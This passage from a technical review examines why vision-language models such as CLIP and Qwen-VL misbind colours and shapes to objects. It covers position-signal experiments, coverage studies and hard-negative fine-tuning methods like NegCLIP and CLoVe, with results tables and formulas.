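D = \mathbb{E}[x_B - x_A], \qquad K_A' = K_A + D, \qquad K_B' = K_B - D
$$

*x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub> are the average keys of the objects at the two positions in one picture, and *K*<sub>A</sub> and *K*<sub>B</sub> are the keys that were edited. Each picture held four objects, and the model had to give the colour of one of them. After the edit in layers 21 to 28, it gave the colour of the object at the other position in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair. The same edit in earlier layers had far less effect. Since *D* is an average over many pictures, it contains little information about the colours of particular objects, so this is strong evidence that the model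 looks up features by position.

In the ICLR version of their paper, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found these stages in seven open models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. They also tested pictures of two coloured animals against realistic backgrounds. Editing the position signals redirected the answer to the other animal more than 79% of the time in every model, for each of the three kinds of head. These figures come from the best of many settings for the strength of the edit and the number of heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, switching off the 250 most important of 2,560 heads reduced counting accuracy to zero, while switching off the 500 least important left it close to 70%.

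These results complicate the comparison with hurried human vision. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) suggests that such models may misbind because they process all patches in parallel, with no explicit step that selects a location. But the position heads appear to be a learned version of that step, since they select one object's location at a time as the model writes.

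### When the position signal weakens

Assouel and colleagues then compared scenes whose objects had distinct features with scenes whose objects shared features. With nine objects, the distinct scenes used nine colours and nine shapes, and the shared scenes used every combination of three colours and three shapes. The model's internal vectors reflected object positions less accurately in the shared scenes, both at the words for objects already described and at the point where the model had to name the missing object.

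The researchers replaced the weak signal to test whether it caused the errors. In the 2025 experiments, they took the model's internal vector at the last word of the caption in layer 18, averaged it over distinct scenes in which the missing object had the same position, and inserted the average into the shared scenes. In the 2026 experiments, they replaced only the outputs of the heads that select the position. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows how much of the accuracy lost to shared features the replacement recovered.

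| | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared, signal replaced | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 9 objects (2025) | 99 | 89 | 94 | 50 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 objects (2025) | 79 | 59 | 70 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2026) | 91.2 | 69.0 | 80.1 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2026) | 89.9 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 29 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (2026) | 75.0 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 31 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2026) | 70.3 | 27.5 | 32.1 | 11 |

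Assouel and colleagues conclude that failures of the position signal cause binding errors. Their causal experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the later heads can often fetch the right features once they have a good position signal. The replacement signal came from scenes with the missing object in the same place, so it supplied the correct location, which is a large part of the answer and would help whatever had gone wrong earlier. In most of the models, however, more than half of the loss remained even with the correct location, so either the replacement was imperfect or sharing features also causes errors elsewhere.

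The 2025 paper leaves open why shared features weaken the signal. The way attention works suggests a reason. Suppose a head searches for a red square and gives each object a score of 2 for every feature it has in common with "red square". The red square scores 4, other red objects and other squares score 2, and everything else scores 0. If *k* objects share one feature with the target and *m* share none, the weight on the red square is

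$$
\frac{e^4}{e^4 + k\,e^2 + m}
$$

With nine objects that share no features, *k* = 0 and *m* = 8, and the weight on the correct object is 0.87. With three colours combined with three shapes, *k* = 4 and *m* = 4, and the weight falls to 0.62. The rest goes to the wrong objects, so the head retrieves a blend of several positions. If the code were conjunctive, a red circle would score no higher than a blue one, and the weight would stay at 0.87. The scores are invented, but the example shows how a compositional code can cause interference even when every object has its own tokens.

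### What the model attends to

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested both parts of this account, the code and the attention. They first showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B single letters in every combination of four colours and four shapes, each at 81 positions. For each combination, they averaged the vectors of the patch containing the letter, and measured how similar the 16 averages were to one another. In a compositional code, a red L should be moderately similar to a red T and a blue L, while in a conjunctive code it should resemble only itself. The model's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

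A purely compositional code would also produce a correlation of about 0.63, so that figure is not evidence that the code is partly conjunctive. If the compositional pattern is 1 for identical combinations, 0.5 for those that share a feature and 0 for the rest, the two ideal patterns correlate at 0.63, because both are 1 for identical combinations. The 0.93 is therefore the informative figure. LLaVA-1.5-7B also fitted the compositional pattern better than the conjunctive one (0.83 against 0.56), as did Gemma-3-12B, though less closely (0.62 against 0.46).

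These pictures contained only one object, so they show only how the models represent an object by itself. To study crowded scenes, Haputhanthri and colleagues used displays of one target and 49 distractors, divided about equally between those with the target's colour, those with its shape and those with neither. Qwen2.5-VL-7B directed most of its attention to the distractors that shared a feature with the target, as the toy calculation predicts. Training the model to point at each object in turn reduced this attention.

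Haputhanthri and colleagues say that this confirms the cause of the errors, but the first analysis only measures where attention goes, not whether the model was wrong more often on displays where distractors attracted more attention. Attention to similar objects can also be part of a good search. According to Wick, later theories of human search hold that people looking for a red T search faster by largely restricting their attention to red items.

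Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, measured interference through the overlap between concepts. For each colour, they averaged the patch vectors of objects of that colour and subtracted the average over all concepts. The result, scaled to length one, is a concept vector *v*. They did this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B. To check that the vectors matter to the models, they replaced one concept with another in every token *h*:

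$$
h' = h - (h \cdot v_A)\,v_A + (h \cdot v_A)\,v_B
$$

The formula removes the part of *h* that points along concept A and adds an equal amount of concept B. When A was red and B was blue, Qwen2.5-VL-7B described a red rose as blue.

Savietto and colleagues also found that the models made more errors, or were less confident, when the concepts in a search or a colour comparison had more similar vectors. The replacement experiment shows that the vectors influence what the models report, but the link between similarity and errors is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't make two concepts more or less similar and then measure the change in errors. Similar colours may also be harder to distinguish for other reasons, and a model that mistakes orange for red has made a recognition error even if it binds colours to objects perfectly.

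### Neurons that respond to several features

A related proposal is that features interfere within individual neurons of the image encoder. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) recorded the activations of 24,576 neurons in CLIP L/14 while it processed 500 pictures of simple shapes in various colours and positions. For each neuron, they took the 30 pictures that activated it most and counted how often each of 16 features occurred in them. Some neurons were clearly selective for a few features, such as one in the sixteenth layer that responded most strongly to circles, squares and the colour pink.

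Interpretability researchers use "superposition" to mean that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting each neuron take part in several. This differs from the superposition catastrophe, in which the codes of several objects add up. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues suggest that sharing neurons leads to binding errors, because a neuron that responds to both "red" and "square" makes the two hard to separate. They found that pairs of features with more neurons in common lay closer together in CLIP's final image vectors, and that these vectors were more often nearest to the wrong feature for such pairs.

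They describe the correlation as weak and call for more direct causal evidence. Their error measure also tests recognition, since it records whether a picture's vector lies closest to the average for the correct feature, not whether the vector assigns that feature to the right object. A neuron that responds to several features is not necessarily a problem for binding, because a conjunctive code depends on units that respond to colour and shape together.

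The study's clearest example of a binding failure comes from one picture of a red square and a green circle. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues mapped which regions raised CLIP's score for "a green square", the map highlighted both objects. This looks like partial matching, with "green" and "square" matched separately, but one picture can't show how common this is or whether the shared neurons cause it.

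### Repeating the search tests on newer models

Zhang and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison with people, showing the same displays to 1,250 participants and three small Google models (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B). Each display had between 4 and 256 items, and the target was always a solid yellow square or cube. The models did not reason in writing before they answered.

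When the target had a unique colour, the models' error rates stayed below 5% at every display size. On the harder conjunction searches, error rates reached 40% to 50% in large displays, close to chance. Across the 18 types of display, the models tended to make more errors where people did (rank correlation 0.82). Zhang and colleagues point out that a shared order of difficulty may reflect the displays rather than a shared mechanism.

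One result fits the triplet account especially well. The target was a yellow square, and in one condition the distractors were yellow circles and blue squares. In another, some of these were replaced with blue circles, which share neither the colour nor the shape of the target. People did not find the second condition harder, but the models did, and in large displays they tended to report a yellow square whether or not there was one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models don't benefit from grouping similar items. Another possible explanation is that a yellow circle, a blue circle and a blue square form a triplet, which makes an illusory conjunction of yellow and square more likely.

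Other errors did not involve combining features. When the distractors were textured yellow squares, so that only the surface distinguished the target, the models missed the target about half the time among 256 items. This search requires only one feature, which the models probably failed to see in small, crowded shapes.

Wick tested stronger models in June 2026 on a conjunction search for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Every model was perfect when the target had a unique colour. In the conjunction search with 32 items, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, and the reasoning model o4-mini 54%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 90%, or 98% when it could reason first. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also reached 98%.

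The weaker models' errors were almost all missed targets, not illusory conjunctions. A model that combined the red of an L with the shape of a black T would report a red T that wasn't there, but the models made almost no false reports. GPT-4o scored 50% because it answered "no" to nearly every display and so missed nearly every target. It may have lost track of the letters or settled on "no" when unsure.

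The two strongest models reached 98% in different ways. GPT-5.5 wrote more reasoning as the displays grew, about five additional tokens per item when the target was present, much as people take longer to search larger displays. Claude Opus 4.8 typically used only about five tokens in total. In another test, Claude had to say whether any bar was tilted. When all the bars were vertical, it was right in only 51 of 100 displays, although this search depends on one feature and requires no binding.

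Opus 4.8's success with so little written reasoning is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network must confuse objects when it processes them together. Frankland and colleagues' argument doesn't include a specific limit on the number of objects, so a larger model may have a higher limit, which a display of 32 letters doesn't reach. Opus 4.8 may also search in several steps across its layers without writing anything down. Wick could not look inside the model, and Assouel and colleagues traced the position signals only in open models, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters.

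## Does training on more combinations solve it?

The four explanations imply different effects of training on more combinations. If dual encoders fail because binding seldom helps on their training data, or because each encoder has memorised its own code for every combination, the same architecture should learn to bind once training covers enough combinations. If one vector can't represent a scene, or if objects that share features interfere whenever a network processes them together, the errors should persist even with wider coverage. Coverage here means the share of possible objects that occur in training, for example 14 of the 24 combinations of eight colours and three shapes.

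### Coloured shapes left out of training

Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of those 14 coloured shapes. They used 2 of the other 10 for validation and the remaining 8 for the final test. Each question had five possible answers. For a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere, the right answer might be "red cube", and the wrong ones "red sphere", "yellow cube" and two other coloured shapes. A third task asked for positions, with answers such as "cube behind cylinder". The table shows accuracy, with guessing at 20%.

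| | CLIP, training combinations | CLIP, held-out combinations | Fine-tuned, training combinations | Fine-tuned, held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 94.2 | 92.4 | 99.0 | 78.5 |
| Two objects | 27.0 | 31.4 | 86.9 | 0.25 |
| Positions | 26.8 | 0.0 | 49.6 | 0.0 |

CLIP recognised single objects well without extra training. With two objects, its accuracy was about one third, the score a model would get by ruling out the two random answers and guessing among the three that fit the colours and shapes in the picture.

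Fine-tuning taught the model the training combinations but made it almost always wrong on the others, because of how Lewis and colleagues divided the objects. All eight test objects are cubes or cylinders. For a test picture of a red cube and a blue cylinder, the swapped answers are "red cylinder" and "blue cube", which were both correct answers in training. "Red cube" could appear in training only as a wrong answer, for instance beside a picture of a red sphere and a blue cube. The model therefore learned to reject the right answer and prefer the swapped ones. Its score of 0.25% shows that training on 58% of the combinations can do harm, but not that CLIP can't learn binding. The zeros for positions are even weaker evidence that it can't, because the final test covered only one arrangement, a cylinder in front of a cube, and a model that always preferred certain captions could also score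 zero.

*Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues, 2025) added cones to the shapes and two models to the comparison, ViLT and a diffusion classifier. ViLT is a single transformer that processes the words and image patches together, so it doesn't compress either into one vector before comparing them. The diffusion classifier uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures with the help of a caption. The classifier adds noise to the test picture and chooses the caption that lets the generator predict that noise best.

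The table shows percentage accuracy after fine-tuning. The single-object test offered every coloured shape as a possible answer. The other tests had five options, including two made by swapping attributes or reversing a relation.

| | One object, unseen | Two objects, seen | Two objects, unseen | Left or right, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.2 | 75.4 | 23.4 | 34.8 |
| ViLT | 77.2 | 99.9 | 83.5 | 25.5 |
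| Diffusion classifier | 99.5 | 51.9 | 73.0 | 38.3 |

ViLT was by far the best with two objects but the worst with one. CLIP picked the right label for an unseen object 80.2% of the time when the two wrong answers were other unseen objects, but only 23.4% of the time when the options included swaps and familiar objects. The diffusion classifier did better on unseen combinations than on seen ones. This is hard to interpret as generalisation, because the colours and shapes in each group may differ in difficulty.

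All three models failed on left and right, with none scoring much better than the roughly one third expected from recognising both shapes and guessing the direction. After fine-tuning on these relations, Stable Diffusion was asked for a cylinder and a cone, and it drew the cylinder on the left whichever side the caption specified. CLIP's text vectors for the four captions that relate the same two shapes were close together both before and after fine-tuning.

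CLIP scored much higher on unseen pairs in Pearson and colleagues' test than the 0.25% that Lewis and colleagues reported. Pearson and colleagues suggest that this is because they fine-tuned CLIP only on correct captions, so it was never trained to reject captions that were correct in the test. That agrees with the explanation above, though the two benchmarks also hold out different objects.

ViLT's lead suggests that architecture affects how well a model generalises from the same pictures. But ViLT also had different initial training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of processing words and patches together.

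### Varying coverage from 10% to 90%

Uselis and colleagues, who analysed CLIP's binding function, ran a cleaner test by training small dual encoders from scratch and changing only the coverage. Their scenes were lists of symbols rather than pictures, with one or two objects per scene and one value for each of an object's attributes. One transformer turned the scene into a vector of 512 entries, and another did the same for a query, either a single value such as "red" or a single object such as "red square". Each transformer had about 20 million parameters. The training loss, like CLIP's, pulled each scene's vector towards those of its matching queries and pushed it away from the others.

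Uselis and colleagues included between 10% and 90% of the possible objects in training. Every object in the test scenes was new to the model. The wrong answers were made by swapping attribute values between the two objects in the scene, so a model that behaves like a bag of words can't pass the test.

At low coverage, the models recognised the attributes of new objects but did little better than a bag of concepts at assigning them. Binding improved sharply once coverage was high enough:

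- With 400 possible objects, high accuracy required about half of them, or 200.
- With 2,500 or more, binding began to generalise at about 30%, which is 750 objects out of 2,500.
- With 125,000, accuracy went from below chance at 30% coverage to almost perfect at 40%, which is 50,000 objects.

So as the number of possible objects grows, a model has to see a smaller share of them but a much larger number. However, the models did not need to see most pairings of objects in a scene. At 40% coverage in the largest setting, the 50,000 training objects can form 2.5 billion ordered pairs. The default training run used about 51 million scenes, half of them with one object, so the model saw at most about 1% of those pairs.

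These results are strong evidence that a dual encoder with one vector per scene can bind attributes to objects, at least in scenes with two objects. They also explain part of the earlier failure, because a model has to train on a large share of a set as small as 24 coloured shapes to generalise.

The largest setting has 125,000 objects, which combine three attributes with 50 values each. A model trained on a random 40% of them sees red squares, for example, with about 20 of the 50 values of the third attribute. Almost every pair of values therefore occurs in training, and only the triples are new. In this respect, the test is easier than asking a model to recognise a blue cube when it has never seen one.

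The experiment also had favourable conditions other than coverage. Every training batch could include wrong answers made by changing one attribute of an object or swapping attributes between objects. Ordinary batches lack such near misses, as the section on the training signal showed. Each query also described only one object, so the query encoder never had to work out which adjective belonged to which noun in a longer caption. The experiment shows that a dual encoder can learn to bind when it has both wide coverage and a training signal that strongly rewards binding, but not that coverage alone is enough.

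### Adding and multiplying attributes

Uselis and colleagues then fitted three formulas to find what rule the successful models had learned. Each formula predicts the vector of a two-object scene from its attributes. In the formulas, *c*<sub>ik</sub> is the value of attribute *k* in object *i*, for example "red" for the colour of the first object. Each value has a learned vector *u*, which is the same for both objects, and two learned vectors *v*, one for each place in the scene. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry.

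$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{additive:} \quad & A = \sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2} u_{k,c_{ik}} \\
\text{product per object:} \quad & A + \sum_{i=1}^{2} v_{i,1,c_{i1}} \odot v_{i,2,c_{i2}} \\
\text{global product:} \quad & A + v_{1,1,c_{11}} \odot v_{1,2,c_{12}} \odot v_{2,1,c_{21}} \odot v_{2,2,c_{22}}
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose red is (1, 2), blue is (2, 1), square is (1, 4) and circle is (4, 1). The additive formula gives (8, 8) both for a red square with a blue circle and for a blue square with a red circle. Multiplying color and shape elementwise within each object, then adding the objects, distinguishes the two scenes. The first becomes (1, 8) + (8, 1) = (9, 9), and the second becomes (2, 4) + (4, 2) = (6, 6).

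The global product needs the separate vectors for each place to tell the two scenes apart. Multiplying all four vectors above gives (8, 8) for both scenes, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. If "red" has one vector as the colour of the first object and another as the colour of the second, the products can differ.

All three formulas predicted which attributes were present in scenes of new objects. The additive formula failed to predict which attributes belonged together, while the formulas with products succeeded. The global product did best, especially with many possible objects. This fits the idea that the models learned a reusable rule. With 50 colours and 50 shapes, 100 vectors *u* and 200 vectors *v* are enough to describe all 2,500 objects in either place, so a model that has learned these vectors from some of the objects can work out the rest.

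To check this more broadly, Uselis and colleagues fitted the global product to about 500 models with different training settings. The better a model handled unseen objects, the better the global product described its vectors. For DINOv2, the global product recovered the attributes but almost none of the objects, as it had for CLIP.

Similar experiments with pictures of squares with coloured borders gave the same results for the product formula, even when noise covered the image and the squares overlapped. This matters because the objects in a picture, unlike the symbols in a list, have no set order.

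The link between products and generalisation is a correlation, since Uselis and colleagues didn't force any model to multiply. Lewis and colleagues came close to doing so in 2022, when they replaced CLIP's text encoder with simple rules for combining one vector per word and trained the word vectors to match CLIP's fixed image vectors. Multiplying the colour and shape vectors scored 86.7% on two-object scenes with training combinations and 0.1% on held-out ones. The two-object test favours familiar wrong answers, but multiplying also scored only 5.4% on single objects with held-out combinations, where adding the vectors scored 85.2%. Multiplying the word vectors helps little if the image vectors follow a different rule.

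### More images or more varied images

Single objects are a useful comparison because they need no binding. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image networks to name two attributes of one object, such as its colour and shape, and tested them on unseen combinations. With three values per attribute, accuracy was still 60–80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones, even with four times as many training images.

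This result is less surprising given that each value in the experiment occurred in only one combination. If every red thing in training is a square and every square is red, the network can't learn whether "red" refers to the colour or the shape, however many such images it sees. The experiment shows that more examples of the same combinations can't replace variety, but not how much extra data helps when the combinations already vary.

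Training on a larger share of the combinations helped. Below about 10%, the networks performed at chance on new combinations. Between 25% and 75%, they reached 60–80% accuracy. Above 75%, they exceeded 90% on most of the datasets, and an object's vector was close to the sum of its attributes' vectors.

Such sums make generalisation easy in principle. If red square = red + square, and likewise for the others, then

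$$
\text{blue square} = \text{red square} - \text{red circle} + \text{blue circle}
$$

and a network that has seen the three objects on the right can recognise the fourth. The 2025 paper proves that, with perfect sums and independent attribute vectors, two combinations per value are enough. With 50 values per attribute this is 100 of the 2,500 combinations, or 4%. Real networks needed far more because they don't start with this structure and find it only when the data leaves them little choice.

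Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that such sums, with different attributes in perpendicular directions, are also necessary for recognising attributes in every new combination. They found only part of this structure in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, and models with more of it did better on unseen combinations. These findings are about naming attributes. When there are two objects, a pure sum loses which attribute belongs to which object, so the successful dual encoders needed products as well.

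Adding more combinations to training can also lower accuracy if some are still missing. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on photographs and other styles, such as clip art and paintings, then tested them on sketches of classes they had seen only in those other styles. Models trained without any sketches were right 30.1% of the time. Adding sketches of other classes lowered this to 28.1%, possibly because the models learned that a sketch always shows one of those classes. Adding sketches of classes that weren't among the possible answers instead raised accuracy to 36.9%. For comparison, training on sketches of the tested classes themselves gave 44.3%. The models fine-tuned by Lewis and colleagues apparently learned a similar shortcut, preferring answers that had been correct before.

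### How often pairs occur in web data

Researchers can't choose which combinations appear in hundreds of millions of web captions, but they can count them and check whether the counts predict accuracy. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025), Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues searched the training data of several CLIP models for the objects in two standard photo collections. They kept only test items whose objects all occurred in training but never all together, and measured how often CLIP ranked the right picture among its top ten for a caption.

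CLIP did about as well on these new groups of objects as on familiar ones, and only slightly worse when it had to find captions for pictures. Its success depended on the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies,

$$
f_{\text{avg}} = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{n} f(o_j)\Big)^{1/n}
$$

where *f*(*o*<sub>j</sub>) is the number of training examples that contain object *o*<sub>j</sub>. For objects that occur a million times and a hundred times, this is 10,000, so a rare object lowers it greatly. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP can recombine objects it knows well, and that balancing how often objects occur would help more than simply adding data.

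This result is encouraging for compositional generalisation but not for binding, because finding a picture of a dog and a surfboard requires only a detector for each. Wiedemer and colleagues warn that attribute binding may be less predictable. Some of the supposedly new combinations may also have appeared in training. An object was counted as present in a training example only if both the caption and an image tagger named it, so a photograph of a dog with a surfboard wasn't counted as containing both if its caption mentioned only the dog.

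Qu and Xie reached a less favourable conclusion. They generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an object from ImageNet's categories with a second thing, and had CLIP name the ImageNet object. Accuracy rose with how strongly the two words were associated in the training captions (correlation 0.97). It was about 14 percentage points higher for the most associated 5% than for the least associated 5%. Pasting a small picture of an unlikely object onto a real photograph lowered accuracy by up to 10 points.

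The two studies' results are compatible because their tasks differ. When CLIP must choose one category out of a thousand, seeing another object that often appears with the correct one helps, since a frying pan makes "spatula" more likely. CLIP doesn't need this help when a caption names both objects. Neither task tests whether CLIP can tell which property belongs to which object.

Larger models depended on familiar pairs nearly as much as smaller ones. In Qu and Xie's test, the gap was 14.8 points for the smallest encoder and 13.4 for the largest, and larger encoders did only modestly better on CompoSET. Fine-tuning on photographs with pasted objects reduced the gap to 1 point on other such photographs but hardly changed it on the generated pictures.

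*CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* reports that, in all nine CLIP models tested, binding accuracy on synthetic scenes fell steadily as fewer of the bindings had occurred in training. It also found that in ARO's attribute test, 79.8% of the correct captions shared pairings with COCO, a common source of fine-tuning data, compared with 41.8% of the captions with swapped attributes. A model fine-tuned on COCO can therefore score higher on this test by preferring familiar pairings, without binding any better. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) attributes binding errors in diffusion classifiers to learned pairs of colours and objects, after comparing fruit in natural colours with pictures such as orange strawberries and purple bananas.

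### Web coverage and the 30% threshold

Web captions cover few of the possible combinations. Uselis and colleagues (2025) mapped which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M and found that most of the possible pairs were absent. Even plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or missing. *SuperCLIP* counted keywords in 10 million captions from DataComp-1B, another web collection. Only 216 mentioned both a cat and a car, and only 6 of these also mentioned orange or grey. Captions that describe several things are also scarce. According to *DOS* (2025), over 63% of LAION-400M's captions contain fewer than three noun phrases. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found that captions in the larger LAION-2B rarely describe spatial relations. This may help explain why models confuse left and right.

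This does not show that web data falls short of the 30% threshold, because the two measures differ too much. Many missing pairs, such as "liquid bed", describe nothing that anyone would photograph, so the share of sensible pairs that do occur must be higher. But the controlled experiments sampled objects about equally often, while on the web a few pairs are very common and most are rare. Nobody has measured how the threshold changes with thousands of nouns and adjectives or with such uneven frequencies.

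Low coverage also can't explain why CLIP fails on swaps of common colours between common objects, which it must have seen together in training. More ordinary web captions would add rare combinations but few of the near misses that train a model to match attributes to the right objects. So coverage is probably necessary for handling unfamiliar combinations, as it was for the captioning models that never saw a white dog, but not sufficient for handling familiar ones.

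Researchers could test whether coverage of combinations is the main limit by giving an existing CLIP model trained on LAION-400M two sets of swap tests, one built from colour-object pairs that are common in that dataset and one from pairs that never occur in it. If accuracy is high for the common pairs and low for the absent ones, coverage is the main limit. If accuracy is near chance even for the common pairs, coverage isn't the main limit.

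New training runs would be needed to tell whether data or architecture is the problem. The controlled experiments of Uselis and colleagues used synthetic scenes with at most two objects, while the evidence for a limit on what one vector can hold comes from scenes with 18. A decisive experiment would train the same dual encoder on pictures with 2, 4, 8 and 16 objects, at several levels of coverage, with and without swapped wrong answers in the batches. It would also give the same training to a model that processes the patch tokens directly, such as ViLT. If coverage and training signal are the problem, the dual encoder should bind attributes to objects correctly at every number of objects once both are adequate. If the single vector is the problem, the dual encoder should start to fail in crowded scenes, even on objects it saw in training, while the model with access to the patches keeps working.

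## Does fine-tuning on near-miss captions teach binding?

Uselis and colleagues trained dual encoders from scratch, and the encoders learned to bind with the help of wrong answers in which attributes were swapped. Web captions contain hardly any such near misses, so researchers who want to repair an existing model usually make their own. These are called hard negatives, meaning wrong captions, images or answers that differ from the right one in a single detail.

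### How NegCLIP changes the loss

Later methods follow NegCLIP, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues made in 2022 by fine-tuning CLIP B/32 on COCO photographs. A program swaps two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases in each caption, so "a horse eating grass and a zebra drinking water" becomes "a zebra eating grass and a horse drinking water". For each photograph in the batch, the program also adds one of the three photographs that CLIP rates as most similar, along with that photograph's true and altered captions.

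A batch of *N* images now has 2*N* captions, and the loss for the images becomes

$$
L_I = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{ik}/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s'_{ik}/\tau}}
$$

where *s*<sub>ik</sub> is the similarity of image *i* and true caption *k*, and *s*′<sub>ik</sub> is its similarity to the altered version of caption *k*. The loss for the captions stays as it was. It covers only the true captions, because no image matches an altered one.

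Suppose a batch has four pairs and the temperature is 0.07. As in the earlier example, both models give the right caption a similarity of 0.3 and unrelated captions 0.1, but the bag-of-words model gives the swapped caption 0.3 while the binding model gives it 0.1. Without swapped captions in the batch, both models have a loss of 0.16. Adding one for each pair raises the binding model's loss to 0.34 and the bag-of-words model's to 0.85. This difference of about 0.51 rewards binding in every batch.

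Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on near-miss captions raised accuracy on their own ARO benchmark from 62% to 71% for attributes and from 63% to 81% for relations. On the benchmark's test of word order in COCO captions, where guessing gives 20%, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%.

### What the text encoder can learn instead

A third kind of model would reach the same loss of 0.34 without binding anything. Its text encoder detects the odd wording of an altered caption and gives that caption a low similarity to every image. NegCLIP's loss never penalises this, because no altered caption has a matching image. The shortcut works whenever altered captions can be told from real ones by their wording alone.

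Tests with one image per item can't detect the shortcut. In the notation of the matching tests, the right caption scores higher than the wrong one on its own image whenever *p* + *r* is positive, where *p* is the caption bias and *r* the matching term. If the wrong caption is always the altered one, a model with a bias against altered captions can pass even when *r* is zero. ARO's word-order test is especially vulnerable to this because one of its four wrong captions shuffles nouns and adjectives, much as NegCLIP's training does.

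What models learn from near-miss captions can be narrow. In *HNC*, Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2023) trained ViLBERT and VisualBERT, two models from 2019, on FOIL, a collection of captions with one wrong word each. VALSE, a benchmark of altered captions, has a section of the same kind, on which the two models scored 77% and 79%. On the rest of VALSE they averaged 50.9% and 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%.

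Dönmez and colleagues then built 16 million captions in which the wrong detail comes from elsewhere in the same picture. If the picture shows a teal bowl and something white, the wrong caption may call the bowl white, so the model can't reject it just because white is absent. On a test that people wrote to the same templates, training on these captions raised accuracy from 48.3% to 66.4% for ViLBERT and 67.9% for VisualBERT. On VALSE, the two models reached only 53.0% and 54.4%. They scored about 58% on captions that swap who does what to whom.

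### Replacing words and averaging weights

Castro, Ziai and colleagues (2024), in *CLoVe*, tried to get the gains of NegCLIP without its side effects. They changed three parts of the recipe:

- The captions come from LAION-COCO, a collection of 600 million web images with machine-written descriptions. Ordinary web captions make poor hard negatives, because a program may change a word that describes nothing visible.
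- The wrong captions come from REPLACE, a method from the SugarCrepe paper that puts a related word in the place of one object, attribute or relation.
- After fine-tuning, each weight of the model becomes an average of its old and new values, *w* = (1 − *α*)*w*<sub>old</sub> + *α* *w*<sub>new</sub>, with *α* = 0.6. A weight that moved from 0.50 to 0.60 ends at 0.56.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. SugarCrepe's swap score is the average of the accuracies on swapped objects and swapped attributes, and the last column shows accuracy at naming objects in ordinary photographs.

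| | ARO attributes | SugarCrepe swaps | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 63.5 | 62.3 | 63.4 |
| NegCLIP | 70.5 | 75.3 | 55.8 |
| REPLACE | 71.2 | 74.8 | 52.9 |
| CLoVe before averaging | 69.0 | 76.1 | 53.1 |
| CLoVe | 69.7 | 74.6 | 62.8 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported no substantial loss on ordinary tasks, but NegCLIP shows a large drop of almost eight points on ImageNet. This is probably partly because NegCLIP was fine-tuned on COCO, which lacks 700 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Averaging recovers nearly all the lost recognition.

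The swap column is harder to explain if hard negatives teach binding. NegCLIP trains on swaps, while REPLACE trains on single new words, most of which a model can reject because they fit nothing in the picture. Yet REPLACE does as well as NegCLIP on SugarCrepe's swaps. CLoVe's much larger training set of a billion examples didn't help either. SugarCrepe balances its captions against text-only models, so a gain of 12 points there must reflect more than the ability to spot clumsy sentences. It may come from closer attention to wording in general. On CompoSET, where the pictures change too, CLoVe scored 5.5%, less than NegCLIP and only about a point above the CLIP model both started from.

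### Giving the wrong caption its own picture

If an altered caption had a matching picture, a text encoder that gave it low scores everywhere would lose as much as it gained. Patel, Kusumba and colleagues (2024), in *TripletCLIP*, supplied such pictures. They considered rule-made captions such as "a person riding on four slope" too unnatural to illustrate, so a language model wrote one fluent wrong caption for each true one. An image generator then drew 13 million pictures to match. Their loss applies NegCLIP's loss twice:

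$$
L = L_{\text{Neg}}(X, Y, Y') + L_{\text{Neg}}(X', Y', Y)
$$

The first term pairs the photographs *X* with the true captions *Y* and uses the altered captions *Y*′ as wrong answers. The second term pairs the generated pictures *X*′ with the altered captions and uses the original captions as wrong answers.

Researchers trained small CLIP models from scratch on 8.6 million image-text pairs with machine-rewritten captions. The table shows the models' accuracy, in per cent, on parts of SugarCrepe.

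| Wrong captions and pictures in training | Replaced relation | Swapped objects | Swapped attributes | All seven kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 53.5 | 57.7 | 63.5 |
| Rule-made swaps, as in NegCLIP | 63.2 | 66.5 | 62.3 | 68.0 |
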